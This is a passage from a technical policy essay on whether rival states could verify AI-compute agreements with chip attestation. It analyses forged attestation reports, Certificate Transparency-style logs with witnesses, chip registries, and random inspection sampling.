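| Third party with a stolen or broken key | A violation by either side, or a public demonstration of forgery | Collapse of the agreement |

Tricking the other side into sending its secrets may be the most tempting of these. Suppose the two states agree to test models inside a TEE on neutral premises. The prover's software asks the TEE for an attestation report containing a public key that the TEE generated. It checks the report, encrypts the model weights with that key and sends them. If the TEE is really a program on an ordinary server, the program's owner has the matching private key and can read everything the prover sends. The prover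 sees a valid report and a plausible test result, and might never learn of the theft.

This forgery has to work only once, while a prover hiding chips has to keep up the deception for months. Testing on the prover's own premises would remove most of the opportunity for forgery. Cankaya's design applies this approach strictly and doesn't let confidential data leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form.

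Fabricating a violation is riskier for the forger. The verifier would have to persuade other governments, and exposure would show that the home state controls the vendor's signatures, which would hurt the vendor's sales everywhere. The prover could also invite inspectors to examine the accused machine, and an honest prover would want to. A fabricated report would therefore work best for a forger who wanted a quick justification and did not care much about being found out later.

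A third party, such as a state that opposed the agreement or a group that wanted AI development to continue, would have an easier task, because it could discredit the attestations without fooling anyone for long. It could publish a convincing false report from a Chinese data centre and then one from an American data centre, or openly show that it could sign anything. DigiNotar's intruder ended confidence in the whole company with a few hundred false certificates, and the Dutch government had to replace the DigiNotar certificates it used.

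### How forgery protects the guilty

The possibility of forgery also weakens genuine evidence. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the prover is cheating, and that a cheating prover would produce an incriminating report half the time. If an honest prover has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing to produce such a report, receiving one raises the probability of cheating to about 96 per cent. If forgery raises the honest prover's chance to 5 per cent, the same report raises the probability of cheating to only about 34 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Third countries, which have less information than the verifier and may not trust its government, would probably discount the report even more.

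A guilty state could exploit the possibility of forgery merely by claiming that the vendor had cloned its chip, that a thief had the key or that someone had broken the algorithm. The vendor's denial would not resolve the question, because a compelled vendor would deny it too. Even an honest vendor might be unable to rule out theft. Microsoft, for example, failed to explain how it lost its own key. Since December, a state accused on the basis of an Intel attestation report could also cite the NSA's warning.

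Cankaya discusses a milder version of this problem, in which a failed technical check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware error or a software mistake. A state that can blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence on Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence, and proposes that states agree in advance on a procedure for determining whether the cause was error or malice. If attestations can be forged, the procedure would also have to identify who acted maliciously.

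That changes the calculation for a state considering cheating. In the model of deterrence Cankaya adopts, a state is deterred if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. An attestation scheme that detects nine out of ten violations might still fail to deter a state that expects other governments to ignore the evidence.

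## How does a public transparency log work, and could it deceive a rival?

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without readers noticing. If a verifier accepted a chip only when its device certificate appeared in such a list, the vendor could still certify a fake chip, but doing so would leave a permanent public record. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) suggests using logs this way to hold makers of secure hardware accountable for their certificates and firmware.

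Browser makers turned to public logs after the DigiNotar forgeries. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162* describes version 2 of their scheme, Certificate Transparency, and the data structure it uses.

### How a log turns a list into one hash

The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the two hashes below it. For a log with eight entries, the operator works as follows:

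1. Hash each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair. This gives four hashes, covering entries 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8.
3. Repeat the step, which gives two hashes, covering entries 1–4 and 5–8.
4. Hash those two together. The result, called the root, covers all eight entries.

The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is called the tree head. If the operator later changed one character of entry 3, the hashes for 3–4 and 1–4 and the root would all change.

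An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a verifier holds a certificate that is supposed to be entry 3. The verifier hashes the certificate, and the operator sends three more hashes, which cover entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The verifier combines its own hash with the one for entry 4, combines the result with the hash for entries 1–2, and combines that with the hash for entries 5–8. If the final hash matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log, because nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that lead to the same root.

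An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of pairing, so each proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The web's logs have recorded more than ten billion certificates, according to Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. A single log of ten billion would need proofs of 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the list since an earlier tree head. Say the verifier saved the head when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The verifier makes two calculations:

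- It joins the hashes for 1–4 and 5–6, which should give the old root.
- It joins the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, then joins the hash for 1–4 with the result, which should give the new root.

The hashes for entries 1–4 and 5–6 go into both calculations, so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for the log of 1,048,576 entries needs at most 21 hashes.

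A rival state can check both proofs with its own software. If they pass, it knows that the entry is in the list it was shown and that this list has only grown. The proofs don't show whether the entry is true or whether other readers have the same list.

### Certificate Transparency

A certificate authority usually sends a new website certificate to several logs just before issuing it. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.

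Anyone can then read the logs, and a party that checks them for entries that should not be there is called a monitor. A company can watch for certificates for its website that it never requested. In September 2015, Google found one for google.com this way. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it, and Symantec said it was a test. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues judge that the logs have pushed authorities to follow the industry's rules, because those that don't risk losing browsers' trust.

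Google caught the false certificate because it was reading the logs and knew which certificates it had ordered.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Unauthorized certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed because nobody was reading the logs carefully. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, uses this address for a public service that looks up the network addresses of websites for millions of devices. In February 2024 a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued a certificate for the address without asking Cloudflare. It issued eleven more by August 2025. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that an error had occurred when the addresses were entered.

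Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them, but they went unnoticed for a little over 18 months. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the first dated from 18 February 2024, and the first public mention appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025.

Two days later, Zhang (2025) told a public mailing list in *Incident Report* that three were still valid. By then, Cloudflare had received two private reports and misjudged both. It began investigating after Zhang's message, and Fina revoked the last three certificates the next morning. Fina had revoked the other nine earlier, several within minutes of issuing them, but Cloudflare didn't learn of any of them until September.

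Cloudflare was better placed to notice than most companies, because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about suspicious certificates. It admits to three failures. The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that name an IP address. Cloudflare's own names generate too many certificates for staff to review by hand, and it had no adequate filter. Because the alerts were noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own domains.

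Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but Apple's, Mozilla's, Chrome's and Android's did not. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that use its lookup service don't require certificates to be logged, so a forger could have kept the certificates out of the logs and still used them against those programs.

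Under a treaty, a verifier could avoid that last problem by rejecting every unlogged chip, and it would have a stronger reason than Cloudflare to read the log. But the hidden accelerators in the earlier example would need less than a quarter of those 18 months to reach MIRI's strict threshold. Cloudflare also knew which certificates for 1.1.1.1 were its own, whereas only the vendor has a full record of the chips it has made.

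Software can check a log operator's proofs automatically, but finding a false entry requires knowing what the entries should be. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article from a community of log developers, warns that people often do only the first check and assume they have done both.

### Two versions of one log

A government that can compel a chip vendor can probably compel a log operator in the same country, and the vendor might be the operator. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency by stealing the keys of one certificate authority and two log operators, or by coercing them to sign.

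The attacker would use a split view, in which the operator shows two versions of the log to different readers. The victim receives a valid inclusion proof for the version that contains the false certificate, while monitors see the version without it. The operator only adds entries to each version, so both pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing methods fail against this attack, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

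Readers can catch a split view by comparing the tree heads they have received, a practice called gossip. If two heads cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator has signed contradictory statements and can't deny it. If the numbers differ, readers can ask for a consistency proof between the heads, which the operator can't produce if the view is split.

Laurie and colleagues do not specify a method of gossip. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, distinguishes between comparing heads through a separate channel and passing them along with ordinary traffic. Either way, the readers have to reach each other. Syta and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block that contact indefinitely, unless the victim moves to another network.

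A state is not easy to isolate, because the root of a log is only 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, and embassy staff could read it over the telephone.

### Witnesses

Gossip usually finds a split view after the victim has accepted the false certificate. Syta and colleagues proposed a way to check beforehand. They worried that thieves, spies or governments could secretly misuse an authority's signing key, for instance by coercing a software vendor to sign a compromised update for a particular user. In their scheme, independent parties called witnesses also sign each statement, and users reject any statement without enough of these signatures. An attacker then has to control many witnesses or show the forgery to honest ones.

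Their prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into one short signature. The witnesses could refuse statements that were plainly inconsistent, such as two different programs with the same version number. If two certificates conflicted, the witnesses could make the conflict public but could not tell which certificate was correct.

Newer witnesses do less and cost less to run. Under the *tlog witness* specification, a witness needs to store only the latest head it has checked for each log. When the operator submits a new head, it must include a consistency proof from the old one, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. The witness never looks at the entries. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* argues that this makes witnesses cheap enough to offer as a free public service. Its demonstration, a public directory of encryption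 keys, requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which adds less than a second to each update.

Public witness networks exist but are still young. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by trusted custodians. A single Google team is responsible for all of them, and the article calls for more independent operators. In 2026, Google had test and staging witnesses online but was still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a small network operator at much the same stage, which has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. A treaty could reuse the software but should not yet depend on these services.

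### How many witnesses would have to cheat?

Suppose a verifier accepts a tree head only if 4 of 5 witnesses have signed it. An operator with two conflicting heads then needs four signatures on each, or eight in total. With only five witnesses, at least three must sign both heads. An honest witness won't sign both, because the second head doesn't extend the first. The other two witnesses can be honest, since each sees and signs only one version.

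If q of n witnesses must sign each head, at least 2q − n of them have to sign both heads of a split view. Raising q makes a split view harder, but fewer witnesses can be offline before the log stalls.

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must sign both heads | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
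| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |

The last rule gives no protection by itself, because the operator could get three witnesses to sign one head and three others to sign another. Valsorda explains that it can still work if monitors receive signatures from at least 8 of the 10 witnesses. Three plus eight is more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both the head the user saw and the head the monitor saw.

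Syta and colleagues work out the same trade-off for much larger groups. A log with more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand collusion by up to 1,000 of them.

This arithmetic holds only if the witnesses are independent. If three of the five are in the United States, the US government might be able to order all three to sign twice, and the 4-of-5 rule would then not protect China. For the same reason, the 15 ArmoredWitness devices provide little more protection than one witness against an adversary that could compel Google.

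### Witnesses for two rival states

Each state could easily run its own witness, which would need to store only a few hundred bytes per log, but separate witnesses are not enough. In 2022, Niels Möller explained on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds witnessing into its logs, that if a user and a monitor trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each of them a different tree and nobody will notice. The United States and China would be in this position if each trusted only its own witness.

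Drawing witnesses from several countries makes deception harder. Suppose two of five witnesses are American, two are Chinese and one is Swiss, and four must sign each head. To get two conflicting heads accepted, a compelled American operator would need the American and Swiss witnesses to sign both, and it would have to show each Chinese witness a different one. China could expose the deception by comparing the heads its two witnesses had signed. Möller also suggests that witnesses request heads anonymously, so that the operator has to commit to one version before it knows who is asking.

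The states could instead require signatures from both an American and a Chinese witness on every head. As long as each state's witness was honest, the operator could not show the two states different histories. But either state could stall the log by refusing to sign and blaming a faulty server, so the agreement would need a deadline for signing and a procedure for outages.

The signatures could also be a weak point. If 256-bit elliptic curves are as weak as Valsorda suspects, a state might be able to forge signatures from the operator and any witness that uses these curves. The hashes in the tree would not be affected. IPng already publishes a key for ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes, alongside an elliptic-curve key, and a new treaty log could use ML-DSA from the start.

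With these precautions, a split view would be of limited use against a rival state. The verifier would accept a forged device certificate only with an inclusion proof, so the false entry has to be in the version of the log that the verifier reads. If China were checking an American data centre, its own copy of the log would contain the entries for the fake chips.

The operator could hide the entry from third parties who might recognise it as false, such as an honest employee of the vendor or a customer who owned a real chip with the same identifier. China could prevent this by publishing every head it received and asking several other countries to confirm that they had the same one. If theirs differed, China would have the operator's signature as evidence. On the web, an attacker can pick a victim who will never compare heads with anyone, but a government can assign staff to do it every day.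 A careful forger would probably show everybody the fake certificate and bet that nobody could tell it from a real one.

### Late entries and closed logs

An operator can also hide an entry for a short time by publishing it late. In Certificate Transparency, the signed timestamp is only a promise to publish the entry within a period called the maximum merge delay. The operator may also answer requests with a head as old as that delay. Laurie and colleagues therefore calculate that a false certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay before anyone can audit it, or two days if the delay is 24 hours.

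A fake TEE could steal a rival's secrets within two days, although that is too little time to hide accelerators. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer a terabyte of model weights in less than 14 minutes.

The prover can close this gap by requiring an inclusion proof, with witness signatures, before it sends anything. It could also wait a week or so after the entry appears, to give monitors time to read it. Many newer logs already give users inclusion proofs instead of timestamps.

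The web is moving the same way. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each certificate authority keep its own log. A certificate would consist of the log entry, an inclusion proof, and signatures from the authority and other parties that check the log. Part of the reason is the size of post-quantum signatures. One certificate signature and two log timestamps would take up 7,260 bytes under the smallest version of ML-DSA.

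According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), the company plans to start issuing these certificates publicly in early 2027, and nobody will be able to issue one without including it in a public tree. But if enough of the other signers colluded with the authority, they could sign a tree that the public never saw.

An operator can also hide recent entries from a monitor by repeatedly serving it an old head, which will pass every check. Valsorda left this gap in the first version of the key directory, then closed it by checking the time that each witness adds to its signature. A treaty monitor could reject any head that witnesses had not signed within the past day, and treat going longer than that without a newly signed head as a violation.

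Finally, an operator might shut the log down. Laurie and colleagues say the operator should first publish a final head, then keep the log online until every certificate in it has expired or appears in another log. Intel's device certificates last about seven years, so a compelled operator would have years in which it could lose the records.

Even willing operators find it hard to preserve a large log. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that when one web certificate log closed in January 2026, its archive exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes for a single item. The operators shared the archive as a torrent, a file that volunteers distribute among themselves, and asked where it could be kept permanently.

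A witness could not replace the lost entries, because it keeps only the latest head. It could prove that a log with a certain root had existed, but not what was in it. To preserve the entries, the *tlog mirror* specification defines a mirror, a signer that also stores a full copy of the log. Each state could keep a mirror, because a log of chips would be far smaller than the web's certificate logs. Ten million device certificates of 2 kilobytes each would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

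Full copies would also help the states tell deception from malfunction. In September 2025, IPng retired a two-week-old log because a software bug had put incorrect data into two of its more than four million entries. A compelled operator could also blame a bug, but anyone with both versions of a split log could see which entries differed. If the versions differed only in a hundred device certificates that one state had relied on, a bug would be an unlikely explanation.

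## Would a public log of device certificates expose a fake device?

Suppose both states see the same log entries and nobody can remove one. The verifier could then add a fourth condition to its existing three and accept an attestation report only if the chip's device certificate is in the log.

No chip vendor appears to publish a log of its device certificates in 2026. Sakurai compares schemes from AMD, Intel, academic researchers and a group of blockchain companies for establishing who holds a given chip, and none is a vendor's public list of its device certificates. Intel and AMD run certificate services, but these handle one chip at a time, so a customer can't use them to find out how many other chips the vendor has certified.

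### What the entries would look like

Intel and AMD chips need new certificates after security updates, so one chip can have several entries in the log. A monitor would therefore have to group the entries by chip identifier. Its software could then check that each chip has only one public key per version. Two keys for the same chip and version would point to a second device.

An operator can reset an Intel server that has several processors and give it a new identity. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a post by a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, explains that each processor has a permanent registration number. Intel signs a manifest that links the machine's current identity to the processors inside it. The log would have to include these manifests, because otherwise a forged machine could pass as an old machine that had been reset.

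A careful vendor would satisfy all of this by giving each fake device a fresh identifier, one key and a plausible manifest.

### The missing owner

On the web, Google could recognise a false certificate for google.com because it knew which certificates it had ordered. A chip has no equivalent of the website's owner, because the vendor typically creates or collects the key in the factory and signs the certificate before anyone buys the chip. If the device is emulated, the people who know that its log entry is false are the prover, who supposedly owns the device and is using it to cheat, and the vendor, who issued the certificate to help, and both want the entry to stay in the log.

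A log with one fake chip in it looks exactly like the log of a vendor that made one more real chip, so neither China nor anyone else can tell from the entries alone whether the log includes a fake. *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, Cremers and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal proof that more analysis of the log would not help. If observers have seen only things that could also have happened without misuse of a key, no procedure they run among themselves can detect the misuse without risking a false alarm.

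They also prove that misuse can become visible in only three ways:

- An observer sees a message that could never be legitimate, such as a malformed certificate.
- An observer sees messages that can't all be legitimate, such as two keys for one chip and version.
- An observer sees a message that could exist only if the observer had done something, and knows that it did not.

A competent forger avoids the first two. On the web, the third is available only to the website's owner and the certificate authority, because both have to act before a certificate exists. For a chip, usually only the vendor has to act, so the third is available only to the vendor.

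The log would greatly help a compromised vendor, which, unlike a compelled one, is an honest observer. It could compare the log with its own production records and report any entry it did not make. Apple already keeps such records for its own devices. It collects a public key from each device during manufacturing, and its servers don't produce an attestation for a device that doesn't match its activation records. A chip vendor could run a similar comparison every hour. Cloudflare's staff had to judge whether a certificate looked suspicious, but here the software would only have to look for a matching record.

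A thief who stole Intel's root key, or calculated it by breaking P-256, would therefore risk exposure within hours of logging a fake chip, but an insider who could also edit the production records would not.

Milner and colleagues suggest that each certificate also contain a running count of the authority's certificates, or the hash of the previous one. If a thief issued certificate number 5,000,001 and the vendor later issued its own number 5,000,001, anybody could see the conflict. If the numbers never conflicted, the vendor's own system must have issued and counted the false certificate, so the vendor ought to have a record of it.

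This would matter after a forgery was discovered, because a compelled vendor would want to blame a thief. If the false certificate fitted into the sequence, a stolen key would be an unlikely explanation. The vendor could still blame an intruder who had taken control of its signing service, as one did at DigiNotar.

### Fake entries made in advance

The forger can also avoid suspicious timing by adding its entries long before it uses them. A vendor could scatter 1,000 spare identities through its 2026 production and first use them in 2028. They would have the same age, format and witness signatures as the genuine entries around them.

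A waiting period gives no protection here, although it does protect a prover that is about to send secrets to a newly logged TEE. The verifier also could not treat a device's long silence as suspicious, because most chips in commercial use would never have sent it a report.

### Who else knows which chips exist?

The log can't expose a fake by itself, so the verifier needs evidence from someone who isn't involved in the forgery. Several parties handle real chips between the factory and the data centre and could provide it.

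The foundry that manufactures the chip knows how many wafers it processed. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. The wafer count limits how many chips could have been made, but the number of working chips also depends on the yield, the share that pass testing, which companies usually keep secret. On 50,000 wafers, an uncertainty of one percentage point in the yield amounts to 30,000 chips, which would hide the 100 fakes in the earlier example.

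Packaging companies, which join the processor to its memory, come closer to an exact count because they handle each unit after some of the testing. Memory makers can confirm that count because every H100 needs a fixed number of their memory stacks. But if the packagers counted exactly 5,000,000 units and the log listed 5,000,100, scrapped and returned units could easily account for the difference. Comparing totals can expose a vendor that adds tens of thousands of nonexistent chips to the log. To catch 100, the packager would have to record each chip's identifier so that monitors could match the records to the log one by one.

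Shipping and customs records have the same weakness, since they usually give quantities and values rather than certificate identifiers. They are most useful when chips cross a border that neither rival controls. A Taiwanese export record could set a plausible upper limit on the chips an American data centre received from Taiwan, but it would not cover chips that the foundry TSMC makes in Arizona. A Chinese foundry's sales to Huawei create no foreign export record.

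Buyers are better placed, because they can read the identifiers off their own machines, and some designs already call for this. Flashbots describes an Intel scheme for proving who owns a server, in which the cloud company inventories its processors' permanent numbers before vouching for any machine. *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for the open-source security chip OpenTitan, says an owner that runs its own certificate system should keep a registry matching the maker's certificates to the owner's.

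If every neutral buyer claimed its entries in the log, the unclaimed ones would stand out. The forger would respond by having the prover, or a shell company, claim the fakes. But all the fakes would then have to be in the holdings of the prover and its friends, so a verifier could concentrate its inspectors there. Neutral buyers would also object if the prover claimed one of their chips.

An inventory is weaker evidence of where a chip is now. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap*, a short paper on the same subject as the Flashbots post, that a dishonest data centre operator could take a machine out of the building while it was still on the owner's list. The machine would keep producing valid proofs of ownership from its new location until the list changed or the owner's endorsement expired.

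The best place for an outside witness is the point where the vendor certifies the key. Apple has something like this for the servers that handle AI requests from its customers' devices. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, staff inventory each server's components and photograph them in high resolution before sealing the server, then check it again when it reaches the data centre. The server gets its certificate only after several teams have compared data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple (2026) also published an auditor's report on the controls over this system for the year to April 2026.

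Apple chose both the observer and the auditor, which may satisfy its customers but would not satisfy a rival state. Under a treaty, inspectors from both sides could stand at the equivalent point in a chip factory and sign for each key they saw go into a physical chip. The log would then have the honest witness it lacks, but only for chips made after the agreement, and both states would already own huge numbers of older ones.

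### Asking to see the chip

For those older chips, inspectors could check a random sample by picking entries from the prover's declared list and demanding to see the hardware. If a fraction f of the listed devices are fake, the chance that n independent random picks miss every fake is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 per cent fake and 300 picks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent, so inspectors find at least one fake with about 95 per cent probability. With 0.1 per cent fake, they need about 3,000 picks for the same probability.

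| Share of listed devices that are fake | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Almost 100 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 3 per cent | 29,956 |

If a check took a pair of inspectors half an hour, 300 checks would take about four working weeks and 3,000 would take about 40. More inspectors could shorten this. But spreading the checks out would be risky, because the 100 hidden accelerators in the earlier example need only 116 days at full speed to reach MIRI's strict threshold. By then, inspectors making 25 checks a month would have made about 100 and had only a 63 per cent chance of finding a fake.

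Inspectors would need far fewer checks if they sampled from a site's declared accelerators instead of the whole log. One hundred fakes are 1 per cent of a site with 10,000 declared accelerators, but only 0.002 per cent of a log with five million entries. Sampling from the whole log would take about 150,000 checks, many of them on chips in countries that have not joined the agreement.

The chance of finding a fake also depends on how the sampled chips are spread across servers. At eight accelerators to a server, the site has 1,250 servers, and the 100 fakes would probably be grouped in about 13 of them. If inspectors saved time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers (304 chips), their chance of finding a fake would fall from 95 per cent to about 33 per cent. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would raise it to about 97 per cent.

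Inspectors could do all of this without a log, using a list from the site. A log would also fix the set of possible identities beforehand. To swap in new emulated devices after an inspection, the prover would have to use entries that were already public or add new ones that the verifier would see.

### When the prover can prepare

The sampling calculation fails if the prover knows which chips the inspectors will ask for. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are fake, 300 random picks should include about three fakes, so the prover needs only about three real accelerators to satisfy the inspectors. A compelled vendor could keep a few blank chips ready and write the fake devices' keys into them on request.

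Partial preparation also helps the prover. If it can cover nine out of every ten fakes that the inspectors pick, a list that is 1 per cent fake is as hard to catch as one that is 0.1 per cent fake, and the inspectors need 3,000 checks instead of 300. If it can cover all of them, the checks will never find a fake.

So the inspectors should choose the chips on the spot. Each side could write down a secret random number, publish its hash, and then reveal the number. The two numbers together would select the chips, to keep either side from steering the choice. The inspectors would go straight to those slots and disconnect the server from the outside network, so that no outside device could answer in its place. They would then send a nonce and read the certificate from the chip itself.

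An honest prover would have reasons to resist inspections. Removing one accelerator from a training run can halt thousands of others, and some halls may hold work unrelated to the agreement. The two sides would probably settle on some advance notice, but every hour of it would help a cheating prover. If inspectors skipped any chip that was away for repair, a cheating prover would report its fakes as broken, so the agreement should cap the number of absent chips and require the prover to produce them later.

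### Clones and logs of attestations

A cloned device uses a real chip's certificate, which has been in the log since the chip was made, so cloning does not change the log. Random inspections could still catch a clone that stands in for a diverted accelerator, because the inspectors would find no accelerator in the slot, but this would not depend on the log.

The states could also log the attestation reports. One daily report from each of 10,000 chips would make 3.65 million entries a year, or about 18 gigabytes at 5 kilobytes each. Monitors could then look for an identity that appeared in two places, or for contradictory reports from one chip.

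Milner and colleagues use the Common Access Card, the identity card of US defence personnel, to show what such a scheme can detect. In their redesigned protocol, the card commits to a fresh private key at each use, never reveals that key, and must prove at the next use that it holds it. If a spy copies the card and the owner then uses the original first, the copy stops working, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. If the spy uses the copy first, the spy gets in, but the system detects the cloning when the owner next uses the original.

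Detection thus depends on the owner using the original again. A prover that has diverted an accelerator controls both the clone and the original, so it can keep the original from ever sending a report. The log would then contain only the clone's reports, which would look normal. Milner and colleagues point out that if an attacker behaves just as the owner would have and the owner never acts again, nobody else can tell the difference.

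The prover would have a problem only if it wanted to return the chip to the declared site. If each report contained a counter and the clone had sent 100 reports while the chip was away, the chip's counter would be 100 behind, but the prover could have the chip generate 100 unlogged reports to catch up. If each report instead included a hash of everything before it, forming a hash chain, the mismatch would be harder to repair because the chip's chain would differ from the clone's. Even then, the vendor's firmware might copy the clone's chain into the chip, or the prover could declare the chip broken and never bring it back.

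A log of attestations is much more useful to an honest prover that fears a false accusation. If a vendor on the verifier's side cloned one of the prover's chips and signed a report of forbidden firmware, the real chip would still be working, and the prover would see a report in the log that its chip had never signed. It could prove this to others only if the reports contradicted each other, since a guilty state would also deny having signed. If the reports formed a hash chain, two with the same predecessor would show any third country that two devices were using one key, although not which was the original.

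The agreed software could add the chain without changing the chip, because attestation reports have a field that the software fills in. But the chain would have to survive power cuts and repairs, or ordinary faults would look like clones. Chips that lost their place in the chain would need a procedure for starting again, which a forger could abuse.

Milner and colleagues describe similar systems for goods with radio tags, in which each reader along the supply chain writes a random value to the tag, so a cloned tag ends up with a different sequence from the original. Customs officers and inspectors could write such values to an accelerator's storage. The values could expose a clone the vendor made alone, but not one made with the owner's help, because the owner could read them out.

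### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

The working chip registry closest to such a log comes from the blockchain industry. On the day of the TEE.fail disclosure in October 2025, Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, announced that it had joined with Phala, Near, Oasis, Nillion and others to launch Proof of Cloud. Members would check and vouch that one another's servers were in commercial data centres, out of reach of an attacker with a memory interposer. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists eleven members, including iExec, Flashbots, Automata and Aleph Cloud.

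The Alliance aims to create a signed, append-only list that links each processor's identifier to a verified location. According to Sakurai, a machine can qualify if members witness it in person, or if its location is supported by tamper-evident radio beacons or cryptographic evidence, such as proof of what a secure web session contained. A majority of the members must then approve the entry.

The first ceremony took place at Devconnect, a conference for Ethereum developers. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that participants attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They sent random challenges, verified the machines' Intel TDX reports live and compared hashes of the results. They planned to add a sixth machine within weeks.

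Customers use the registry through a server program. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* page describes how the program verifies an Intel or AMD report, extracts the chip's identifier and checks it against lists of approved and revoked machines. If the machine passes, the program returns a signed token. An optional mode requires several parties to sign.

Critics say the service falls far short of the plan. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only the first of three planned levels, human witnesses, is operating, and that checking processors one by one doesn't scale. It also found no public way to query the promised append-only log. The Alliance builds the lists into the server program when it compiles it, using what Sakurai calls a centrally managed database. According to the critics, outsiders have to take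 the Alliance's word for much of the information about a node's physical location and certification, although Phala says that anyone can confirm both for every node.

The registry was designed to show where genuine chips are, not to detect vendors that certify fake ones. Physical witnessing would still expose an emulated device if the witnesses confirmed that the machine in front of them had produced the report. The Alliance also shows how a treaty might replace the missing owner, by having several parties that have each seen the machine sign for it. Five machines are far fewer than 10,000 accelerators, though, and the server program handles only Intel and AMD processors, not NVIDIA's accelerators. The members also benefit from one another's servers being trustworthy, whereas inspectors from rival states would have an incentive to find fault.

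### What a public list gives away

A complete log would reveal how many chips a vendor makes and how fast. Vendors and governments guard these figures. In the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks, and their estimates were much more accurate than those of conventional intelligence. With the sequence numbers that Milner and colleagues propose, an analyst could read the number of chips directly instead of estimating it.

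Buyers' claims would reveal more, because they would show which company or ministry owned which chips. A log of attestations would also show when each machine was running. Phala promises that anyone can look up where a server is. That may reassure a cloud customer, but a defence ministry would see such a record as a list of targets. Flashbots expects some cloud companies to withhold even the technical access needed for stronger proofs of location, partly because it could expose internal details of their platforms. Milner and colleagues note in general terms that sharing data widely makes misuse easier to detect, but that confidentiality limits how widely it can be shared.

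The log could instead hold a hash of each certificate combined with a random number. A verifier that received the certificate and the number from the prover could confirm that the entry was there, and a buyer could check its own chips, while strangers would see only meaningless strings. But monitors could no longer search the log for duplicate identifiers, and the number of entries would still reveal how many chips the vendor had made. The vendor could hide that number by adding dummy entries. A forger could then disguise the entry for a fake chip as a dummy.

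The states could also exempt military chips. The verifier would lose nothing directly, since it would never receive reports from those chips anyway, but it would be accepting a stock of accelerators that it couldn't count. A prover with such a stock would have little need to forge attestations.

A narrower log would cover only the chips each side had declared and would be open only to the two governments and a few agreed witnesses. It would reveal little beyond what was in the declarations. But neutral buyers would be unable to notice if the prover had claimed one of their chips, and the inspectors would have to tell real devices from fake ones almost entirely on their own.

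## Would a public log of firmware releases expose altered firmware?

A log of device certificates can't expose a careful fake, because only the vendor knows which chips exist. Firmware suits a log better, since anyone who has a copy can study what the code does. A log of firmware releases could expose an altered build if three conditions held:

1. The chip reports a hash of every component that could affect its work, including its own firmware.
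2. The verifier rejects any report with a hash that is not in the log.
3. Somebody outside the vendor can get the logged code and judge whether it is safe.

A state can enforce the rejection in its own checking software. The hashes and the code have to come from the vendor.

### What current chips allow

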